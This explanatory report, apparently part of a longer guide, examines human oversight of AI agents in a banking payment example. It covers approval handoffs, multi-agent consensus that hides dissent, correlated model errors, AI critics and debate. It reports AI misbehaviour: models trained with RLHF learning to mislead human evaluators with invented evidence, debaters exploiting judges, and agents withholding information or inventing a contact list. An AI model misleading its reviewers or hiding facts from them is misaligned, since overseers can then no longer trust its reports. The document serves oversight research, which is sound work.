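An approval prompt can also go unanswered because the reviewer is at lunch, asleep or busy with another request. Someone has to decide in advance whether the agent should then wait, cancel the action, go ahead or do something else. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, shuts the agent down in that case.

Waiting for the reviewer is the obvious default for most payments. If 2% of requests are harmful, as in the hypothetical set of 1,000, releasing an unanswered £18,400 payment risks an average loss of £368, so waiting until tomorrow is better unless the delay costs more. Going ahead also treats the reviewer's silence as approval, so a company that allows it has no human review when its reviewers are busiest.

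But waiting for an answer has consequences too. If an agent deletes a supplier's old record and stops before creating the new one, the company cannot pay that supplier. If an agent notices a suspicious transfer leaving a customer's account, doing nothing lets the money go. A temporary hold would be a better default there, because the bank can release it when somebody answers.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks could document what their agents may do, grades actions by how hard they are to undo. Drafts are fully reversible, internal notes are reversible, and blocking a card is partly reversible. A message to a customer is hard to take back, and moving funds or filing a report with a regulator is irreversible. This grading suggests that an agent waiting for a reviewer's reply may carry on with drafts and notes,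 and may place a hold if the bank has authorised it, but must not send the money or the report.

Hsu and colleagues also distinguish agents that fall back to a person from those that fall back to a safe state the company has defined and tested. They argue that falling back to a safe state can be safer if the person is unreliable. Testing matters because a safe state can fail too. A bank might discover only during a test that the agent's hold expires at midnight, or that cancelling a task leaves half its changes in place.

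A company that runs agents can draw three further lessons from the driving rules. It can check that a reviewer is on duty before an agent starts a series of steps it should not leave half-finished. It can keep the agent from resuming on its own after a failed handoff, much as a car that has stopped must not move off without the driver's input. And it can work out how early the agent must ask for a decision. If the clerk needs 15 minutes to reach the supplier, and moving a payment to the next day's run takes another five, a request about a 5 p.m. cut-off has to arrive by 4.40 p.m.

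A reviewer who answers late may also approve something that has changed since the request. The supplier may have cancelled the invoice, or a colleague may have paid it by hand. Before acting on a late approval, the software should compare the current state with what it showed the reviewer, and request approval again if anything important has changed.

### Measuring the handoff

A log that records only "approved at 4.31 p.m." does not show which part of a handoff went wrong. Hsu and colleagues propose six measures for agents that work alone until they ask for help. The measures could apply to the £18,400 payment as follows.

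| Measure | What the company would record |
|---|---|
| Trigger accuracy | Whether the agent asks about changed account numbers and leaves routine payments alone |
| Time to acknowledgment | The time from the request until the clerk responds to it |
| Time to competent control | The time from the request until the clerk understands the case well enough to decide it |
| Information transferred | Whether the clerk receives both account numbers and the source of the change |
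| State preservation | Whether the payment and its records are intact when the clerk takes over |
| Actions during the delay | Anything the agent does while the request is open |

Trigger accuracy matters because a reviewer cannot stop a harmful action the agent never asks about. If the agent asks about 80% of harmful actions and the reviewer refuses 75% of those, the company stops only 60% of all harmful actions. An agent can raise the 80% by asking about everything, so the company also has to count unnecessary requests.

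A clerk can acknowledge a request long before deciding on it. The clerk may click on it after 20 seconds, then need another 12 minutes to find the old account number and phone the supplier. If the company measures only acknowledgment, this looks like a fast handoff, and if it rewards fast acknowledgment, clerks will learn to click before they read. A fallback that starts after five minutes without an answer would also switch off too early if a click were enough to stop it. The agent should keep holding the payment until the clerk decides.

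Competent control is the hardest of the six to measure, because nobody can see the moment a person understands. Hsu and colleagues want tests to include delayed handoffs. A company could run such a test by giving reviewers a case whose answer it knows, then recording how long they take to reach the right decision and how often they fail to. An average time that left out the failures would make reviewers look faster than they are.

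Hsu and colleagues would check agents that are supposed to get approval for every important action by looking at how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch planted errors. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent would be classed as one that works alone and asks for help, regardless of its settings. The bank would then have to test the handoff and could no longer cite the approval button as its safeguard. The draft does not yet define which approval times or rejection rates separate careful review from reflex, and its proposals have not yet been tested in real banks.

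## Several agents that report one answer

Even a well-timed handoff can fail if the clerk never sees the decisive fact. This is more likely when several agents have worked on a task, because an orchestrator merges their findings and the clerk sees only the combined result.

Suppose the clerk wants to know whether the new bank account belongs to the supplier before paying the £18,400. The orchestrator gives the question to three agents. One searches the company's email, one searches the purchasing system, and one consults the supplier file and the bank's service for checking account names. The clerk then reads, "All three agents confirm that the account belongs to the supplier."

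The problem starts with the orchestrator's instructions, which tell each agent to find evidence that the account belongs to the supplier, but not evidence against it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government's industry department, cites a study in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

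The email agent finds last Tuesday's message and answers yes, adding that nothing else in the mailbox supports the change of account. The purchasing agent finds the same account number in a note and also answers yes. A colleague had copied the number from the email without recording the source, so the two answers look like separate confirmations. The third agent gets no reply from the bank's service, then finds a different account in the supplier file and answers no.

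The orchestrator shows the answers to all three agents and asks each to reconsider. The third agent switches to yes because two recent sources seem to outweigh an old record. When the orchestrator writes its report from the final answers, it omits the caveat about the mailbox to keep the report short, and it omits the failed bank check because the check produced no finding. The clerk never learns that one agent had disagreed, or that this agent had the only evidence the fraudster could not have planted.

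### Failures between agents

Mitchell and colleagues warn that the interaction between planning, working and evaluating agents can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems. A supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had opened documentation showing that the username was a phone number, but tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it reported only that the credentials were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask for details, and the task failed after repeated login attempts.

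Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 types. Withholding information accounted for less than 1% of all failures, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. Agents much more often acted inconsistently with their own stated reasoning (13.2%), or checked the work wrongly, incompletely or not at all (17.3%).

The figure for withheld information may be too low. A language model labelled most of the traces, and in a test it found 77% of the failures that human experts had marked. Omissions are probably among the harder failures to find, because the reader has to know what is missing. Most of the systems ran on models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current systems fail.

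The weak checks matter when an orchestrator merges agents' answers. ChatDev, a group of agents that writes software, produced a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, although no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall goal, ChatDev's task success improved by 15.6% on a set of programming tasks. In the payment example, the orchestrator checked only whether the agents agreed. A check against the overall goal would test whether their answers establish who owns the account.

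Later work examines how agents influence each other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticised each other's estimates until the minority view disappeared, and another in which later agents turned an early agent's weak evidence into a confident probability without checking it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies such failures among agents that deliberate over several rounds, but it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. This excludes runs in which a mistaken agent gave way to a correct majority, so the study can't show whether discussion does more harm than good.

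### What three matching answers are worth

Suppose each of three agents answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. They therefore agree on 73% of questions and disagree on the other 27%. When they agree, they are wrong about 0.14% of the time (0.1/73). At that error rate, the clerk could reasonably pay without looking further.

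Now suppose that on some questions the agents share one draw, which means that a single answer, right 90% of the time, stands behind all three. This would happen if all three relied on the same email. If s is the share of questions on which they do this, then:

All three right: R = 0.9s + 0.729(1 − s)

All three wrong: W = 0.1s + 0.001(1 − s)

Wrong when unanimous: W / (R + W)

| How often the agents share one draw | All three right | All three wrong | Wrong when unanimous |
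|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.9% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| One question in ten | 74.6% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Half the time | 81.5% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Always | 90.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If the agents share a draw on just one question in ten, a unanimous answer is ten times as likely to be wrong. If they always share one, the clerk learns no more from their agreement than from one agent's answer.

Adding agents doesn't solve this. If ten agents share one draw half the time, their unanimous answers are wrong 7.4% of the time, more often than with three agents. Ten independent agents would all agree on only about 35% of questions, so when ten agents agree, they are more likely than three to have shared a draw.

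Another way to express the loss is as an effective number of votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI systems in a mathematics competition, gives the formula for N attempts whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In the example above, ρ equals s, so three agents that share a draw half the time count as 1.5 votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes, and adding more attempts never raises the count above 1/0.3, or 3.3. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses the same formula to show that a large family of related models can count as roughly one vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for majority votes. If the models' errors are correlated, the vote's error rate does not fall to zero as the number of models grows.

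### How often models err together

Agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, but different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On Helm, a public comparison with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and usually more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

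These percentages cannot be used as s because they describe which wrong answer two models choose once both are wrong, and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The calculation needs the correlation between one model being wrong and another being wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 15 models from nine providers and found an average of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. For three agents that are each right 90% of the time, those values imply that a unanimous answer is wrong about 5% of the time. This is a rough estimate, since the models Chen tested were not all 90% accurate.

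Choosing models from different companies made little difference in Chen's tests. On the easier mix, the correlation was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different companies. On the harder test, it was 0.40 and 0.38. Kim and colleagues also found more similar errors among models from the same company, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them, so a reviewer who saw only the models' names would have had no warning.

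Chen proves that pairwise correlation also doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. If three agents are each right 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair's errors, all three could be wrong on as few as 1% or as many as 5.5% of questions, depending on how the errors overlap. A unanimous answer from them could be wrong between 1.2% and 6.4% of the time. In a larger test with 67 models from 21 providers, all the models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. A company that wants to know how reliable its agents' agreement is should count how often they all fail on questions whose answers it already knows.

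The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, or about 0.65 with methods that are less sensitive to extreme values. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the correct answer lost the vote on about 14% of questions. On those questions, a reviewer given only the majority's answer would not have seen the correct one.

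Some evidence favours mixing models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of different models kept the correlation low enough for voting to work. Chen likewise found that a group of diverse models did better than a group of similar ones when the models were about equally good. Using different models is therefore worthwhile if the alternatives are about as accurate, but it doesn't guarantee independence.

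Different models can also rely on the same false source. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then created an empty file named after the list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

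### What agreement does to the reviewer

A reviewer who knew all this might discount a unanimous answer. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond when several AI advisors agree. Each participant made 50 predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After each prediction, they saw advice from one, three or five AI advisors and made a final choice. Each advisor was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of cases, and a language model put the advisor's reasons into words.

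Participants made better decisions with three advisors than with one on two of the three tasks, and five advisors brought no further improvement. But agreement strongly affected the 89 people who saw three advisors. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched when the majority was right: unanimous | Split 2 to 1 | Kept own answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous | Split 2 to 1 |
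|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Whether a defendant would reoffend | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Whether someone would want a second date | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting advisor roughly doubled or tripled how often people kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong. It also made them less willing to accept the majority's answer when it was correct. After an initial disagreement, people's final answers were no less accurate with a unanimous panel than with a split one, so following a consensus did not hurt them on average, though it did when the consensus was wrong.

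Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the advisors agreed, so unanimous cases may have differed from split ones in other ways. Some participants saw only a few unanimous errors. The advisors appeared one after another, each with its own explanation, whereas an orchestrator may report only that its agents agree.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) controlled how many agents opposed the participant. They had 127 people discuss questions in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition all three agents opposed the participant throughout, in another only one did, and in a third the opposition grew from one agent to three. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them from the start. The difference from the gradual condition was medium to large (Hedges' g between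 0.68 and 1.06). When the opposition grew gradually, participants' confidence rose later but ended higher than it did with a single opposing agent.

Three opposing agents also make more arguments than one, so some of this effect may come from the extra arguments rather than the agents' agreement. Lee and Lee measured how far opinions moved, which doesn't show whether people became more or less accurate. In written comments, some participants grew suspicious when agents sounded repetitive or changed sides without explanation.

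The cleanest test of agreement alone comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which used a single AI system with two parts. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that the system based on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what each part had concluded. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the parts agreed. Seeing the parts agree made people follow the advice more often, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions.

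Participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative here, so they were not foolish to trust it. But given this result, simply adding each agent's answer to a report could make a wrong consensus more persuasive without helping anyone notice a conflict.

The three experiments are weak evidence about decisions like the clerk's. None gave people a merged report on work that agents had done, and none tested whether a note such as "these two answers share a source" leads to more justified refusals. But together they support the narrower claim that people treat agreement between AI systems as evidence even when it isn't.

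### What a merged report should contain

The report in the payment example could have kept everything the clerk needed in a few lines.

| Item | Report on the £18,400 payment |
|---|---|
| Answers before discussion | Email agent: yes. Purchasing agent: yes. Supplier-file agent: no, later changed to yes without new evidence. |
| Sources | Both yes answers use a number that first appeared in an email last Tuesday. |
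| Evidence against | The supplier file lists a different account (supplier-file agent). |
| Missing | The bank's name check did not respond. Nobody has phoned the supplier. |
| Models | All three agents use the same model. |

Agents have to give their first answers before the discussion, because they are no longer independent once they have seen each other's answers. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the other answers while each agent responds for the first time, and suggest varying the order in which agents contribute so that the same agent does not always set the direction. If the software stores the first answers, the agents can then discuss the question without erasing the disagreement. The clerk can also see which agents changed their answers and consider why. An agent that switched after finding a new document gives the clerk a better reason to trust the result than one that switched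 after seeing two votes.

Shared sources are harder to identify. The lineage records described earlier could link files that agents made from the same email, but a colleague copied this number by hand, so no such record exists. Software could still search for the number and find that it appears nowhere before last Tuesday. That is enough reason to warn the clerk that both yes answers may come from the same source.

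Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text, which is useful for failed searches. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent in plain language for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport, and the booking agent wrongly assumes that the traveller leaves from head office. With a form, the booking agent would see that the airport field is empty and ask. A form for the payment would have a field for the bank's name check. The software that calls the bank, not an agent, should fill it in.

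Naming the agent behind each claim lets the clerk open the right part of the trace. Traces are too long to read in full. The first 150 that Cemri and colleagues studied averaged more than 15,000 lines each. In the AI Village, a label showing that an agent had created the contact file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished the file from a real list.

The line about models is the least useful to the clerk, who can phone a supplier but can't do much about two models with similar weaknesses. If the company always uses the same model, it can explain this in training and leave the line out.

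Evidence against the answer should come with an explanation of the conflict. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the disagreement and what it means for the system's reliability, instead of presenting a separate case for each side. For example, "The supplier file lists a different account" is more helpful than "one agent disagreed", because the clerk then knows what to check.

### The cost of reading it

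The longer report has about 65 words, compared with 11 in the original sentence. At 240 words a minute, it takes about 16 seconds to read instead of 3. A clerk with two hours to review 200 payments would spend about 45 more minutes reading, which leaves less time to check doubtful cases. A company therefore has to choose when to show the longer report.

Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, which saves time and avoids displaying agreement that people will overvalue. This works well if the agents' errors are independent. Three such agents, each right 90% of the time, produce a wrong majority on 2.8% of questions, and one agent dissents in 96% of those cases. If the agents are instead always right or wrong together on half the questions, and independent on the rest, the majority is wrong on 6.4% of questions and one agent dissents in only 21%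 of those cases. In the other 79%, all three agents agree on the wrong answer, so a reviewer who is shown only disagreements would miss the error.

The software should therefore show the full report when the agents disagree, and also when several answers rest on a single new source, a check fails, or a payment is irreversible. It should also look at the agents' first answers, since in the payment example the final ones were unanimous.

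Reid and colleagues call it oversight saturation when agents produce more than their reviewers can examine. They expect it to get worse as the number of agents grows, and warn that it can go unnoticed for a long time before a serious error gets through. Besides the checks on reviewers described earlier, such as planted errors, they advise companies to set a maximum workload for each reviewer and to track how long requests wait. If the workload exceeds the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The framework includes no figure for the limit, so each company would have to find its own, for instance by giving reviewers more and more cases with planted errors until they start to miss the errors.

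In the clerk's case, the volume may be manageable. If only five of the 200 payments go to a changed account, showing the full report for those five adds about a minute to the two hours. But the five phone calls, at 12 minutes each, would take half of the clerk's time, leaving about 18 seconds for each of the other 195 payments.

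## AI critics that help a person judge

Unlike the clerk, who can phone the supplier to check an account number, a person who has to approve a long program written by an agent has nobody to ask, and may not know whether the program is right even after reading all of it. They may still be able to judge a specific objection, such as a claim that one line lets strangers open private files. Researchers have therefore built AI critics, models that look for faults in another model's output and describe them to the reviewer. This work assumes that verifying a bug is easier than finding one, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

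### A hidden fault in a long program

Suppose an agent has written a 2,000-line program that should let customers download files only from a folder called `/safedir`. The program checks whether a file's full path begins with `/safedir`. But `/safedir-old/payroll.csv` also begins that way, so a customer who requests it gets the payroll. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) uses a short function with this fault to show what its critic does.

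The critic receives the original request and the program, and writes comments, each attached to a quoted piece of code. In this case it quotes the test and comments that a similarly named folder would get past it, as would a link inside the allowed folder that leads elsewhere. The reviewer can then create a folder called `/safedir-old`, put a file in it and ask the program for that file. If the program returns it, the reviewer has confirmed the first objection without having to understand the other 1,999 lines.

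The critic's suggested repair also needs checking. The critic recommended a stricter comparison of the two addresses, which would block access through the similarly named folder but not through the link, unless the program also works out where links lead. A reviewer who confirmed the objection but accepted the repair without checking it could approve a program that still leaks files.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the reviewer decides between them. Here one model would defend the program and the other attack it. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. The defender might argue that the program converts every address to its full form, which stops customers from typing `..` to climb out of the folder. The attacker gives the `/safedir-old` example. In the next round the defender has to respond to that example, perhaps by claiming that line 300 already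 rejects such folders. The attacker can then quote line 300 to show that it doesn't, which narrows the dispute from 2,000 lines to one.

A debate takes longer to read than a critique, but it protects the program from false objections because the defender has a reason to rebut them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. It depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

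### Training on what looks right

Reviewers need this kind of help partly because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. The first model can do this by being right more often or by seeming right more often.

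Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how people judged model outputs from before and after RLHF training. Thirty-five people checked answers to questions about a long text. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the text. Ten students with Python experience checked programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew which outputs came from before training and which came from after.

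| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's judgments of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, people were wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two answers, which is worse than chance. Those checking programs spent slightly longer on the outputs from after training and wrote slightly more tests, so reviewers had not become lazy.

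The trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied on tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. In one example, the student's tests revealed errors in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but not in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

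The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had little time. The programming result is also not strictly about human approval, because Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs. They instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, after observing that people mostly write simple tests. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. The danger therefore comes from rewarding a check that misses faults, and a company does the same when it trains an agent on the approvals of tired reviewers.

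Since then, researchers have begun to use debate to train models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such studies from the same year. Wells and colleagues improved a model's mathematical reasoning this way, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate led to less exploitation of the training signal than ordinary AI feedback did. Models provided the feedback in both studies, so neither shows whether people would find the trained models' errors easier to catch.

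### The first critics

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. Reviewers found about 50% more flaws with a critic's help. The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, and reviewers with a critic found the intended flaw 50% more often.

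Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could detect that an answer was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. The ability to describe flaws did not clearly catch up with the ability to detect them as models grew, which suggests that a critic may detect a problem without reporting it to the reviewer.

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, moved from summaries to code with a critic called CriticGPT. They paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least some of the time. Other programmers, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT found substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. On code with naturally occurring bugs, programmers preferred the models' critiques to human ones in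 63% of comparisons.

CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. When programmers started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them, they found about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. The programmers helped mostly by removing bad objections, which fits the assumption that judging an objection is easier than finding one.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem was serious. Without a critique, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The difference overstates how much a critique helps, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and because a persuasive critique might lead a person to lower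 a correct rating.

The code in these tests was short. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that arise from the interaction of many lines or files, which are the bugs a reviewer of a 2,000-line program most needs help finding.

### Debate before human judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges questions about science fiction stories they had not read. In a debate, two experts who had read the story defended different answers, one of which was wrong. For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time. The experts could quote limited passages, and the software marked the quotations as genuine. Most of the human experts were on a university debating team, and in some sessions GPT-4 played the expert.

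| Experts | Judges' accuracy with one expert | Judges' accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |

When the advisers were human experts, judges made better decisions with a debate than with a single adviser, and read about two-thirds as much. With GPT-4, debate made no difference, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Human experts who defended a wrong answer on their own fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. That weakness made a single GPT-4 adviser look safer than a more capable model would be.

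The judges' scores show how badly they handled their own doubts. If p is the probability a judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round, the score was:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who immediately answers 50% scores −1. A judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer gives the right one 5% and scores about −4.3. Judges who questioned a single human expert were right 74% of the time but averaged −1.24. Extra rounds lowered this average by at most 0.2, so these judges would have scored better by always answering 50%. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89.

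In 33% of the wrong decisions on human debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could answer the argument that had just persuaded them. Requiring one more round in those cases would be easy.

Researchers have since tested capable AI debaters with human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser about COVID-19. It reports that people judged claims more accurately after a debate, whether they started with mainstream or sceptical views, although the benefit was larger for the mainstream group.

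Carro and colleagues ran the most recent of these experiments, with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The questions concerned little-known technology, such as what policy the United States adopted towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. People chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

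The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. The judges began below 50% because many held a misconception that pointed to the wrong statement. If the debate had only made them doubt that belief and guess, their accuracy would have risen to 50%, about half of the gain. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, so the true final accuracy could plausibly be between 47% and 67%. The final gap of about nine points between debate and a single adviser could also be due to chance.

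Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes in groups and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not help. A company could copy this by having several people read the same debate and vote separately, but it would have to pay for each additional reader.

Carro and colleagues also tested models as judges, which addresses whether a model could replace the reviewer rather than help one. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses a weaker model as the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, it found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. None of these figures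 are estimates of how a person would perform.

### Which kinds of help led to overreliance

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared ways of presenting a model's help to people judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none of it.

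The table covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It compares each group with the people who worked unaided.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations | More accurate (79.3% against 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0% against 61.5%) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (84% to 86%) | Less accurate |
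| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Search results alone | No clear change | No clear change |
| Two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate | No clear change | No clear change |

People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, even though the screen warned them in several places that the output could be misleading. Only search results with quotations improved their overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Another Google DeepMind publication, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives a reason to expect this overreliance, warning that people who receive a ready-made answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

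The one-round debate neither misled people nor helped them. Debate is supposed to expose lies by letting each side answer the other, which a single round does not allow.

Jain and colleagues then divided the work between people and the AI fact-checker. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and majority votes of unaided people were right on 80.6%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, however, people did better than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). When people judged those sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%. Giving the people quotations as well raised it to 91.3%.

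Practice may explain part of the last two points, since people from earlier rounds could return for the final one. In a later round, with more practised people, the unaided accuracy of individual judgments on all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A company that tests an aid on new reviewers would therefore need to retest it once they have experience.

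### The review of 106 experiments

Jain and colleagues' combination did better than either the people or the AI alone, which is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, though they usually did better than people alone.

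People helped by an AI can be more accurate than they were alone and still less accurate than the AI, so the result doesn't show that AI makes people worse. Suppose people are right 70% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 80%. A company that had relied on people alone would see a ten-point improvement from adding the AI, but it would have gained 20 points by letting the AI decide. The pair does worse than the AI because people in this example overrule it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. A company may also keep a person because they bear legal responsibility or know something that nobody told the AI. But if it keeps a reviewer to reduce errors, it should compare the pair with the AI alone.

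Combinations of people and AI did better on tasks where people outperformed the AI, according to MIT Sloan's account of the review. Jain and colleagues created that condition on purpose by picking out the sentences on which the AI was weak. The experiments in the review predate most current models, which have probably made such tasks rarer. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that many experiments gave people little chance to learn how to work with the AI. The fact-checking results only partly support this objection, because people improved with practice but the AI's help then stopped being useful.

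### When the critic misses the fault

A reviewer who relies on a critic can miss whatever the critic misses. If the critic and the agent run on similar models, they may share blind spots, and the earlier evidence on correlated errors suggests that buying the critic from another company may not prevent this. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested models on descriptions of machine-learning experiments with planted flaws. On 290 items, none of three leading models from different companies consistently picked out the flawed version. People with graduate training examined 79 such items and confirmed that 52 contained a real flaw.

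A critic that finds nothing can also make the reviewer less careful. Suppose a reviewer finds 40% of serious faults unaided. With a critic, the reviewer accepts 90% of its correct objections, but relaxes when there is no objection and finds only 10% of the remaining faults. If the critic finds a share c of all serious faults, the share that the two catch together is:

0.9c + 0.1(1 − c)

A critic that finds 80% of faults raises the total share found to 74%, while one that finds 30% lowers it to 34%. In this example, a critic has to find more than 37.5% of faults to be better than no critic. A company can't estimate c, the share a critic finds, from the faults it reports, because those leave out the ones it missed. The company would have to plant faults of the kind its agents make, including some spread across several files.

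### Evidence instead of a verdict

Advocates of critics can reply that the reviewer doesn't have to trust the critic. An objection such as "this program is unsafe" helps little, but the reviewer can try the address `/safedir-old/payroll.csv` no matter who suggested it. The fact-checking results support this, since people who saw quotations without a verdict did no worse when the AI was wrong. For the £18,400 payment, a critic should likewise give the clerk the email and the supplier file rather than a risk score.

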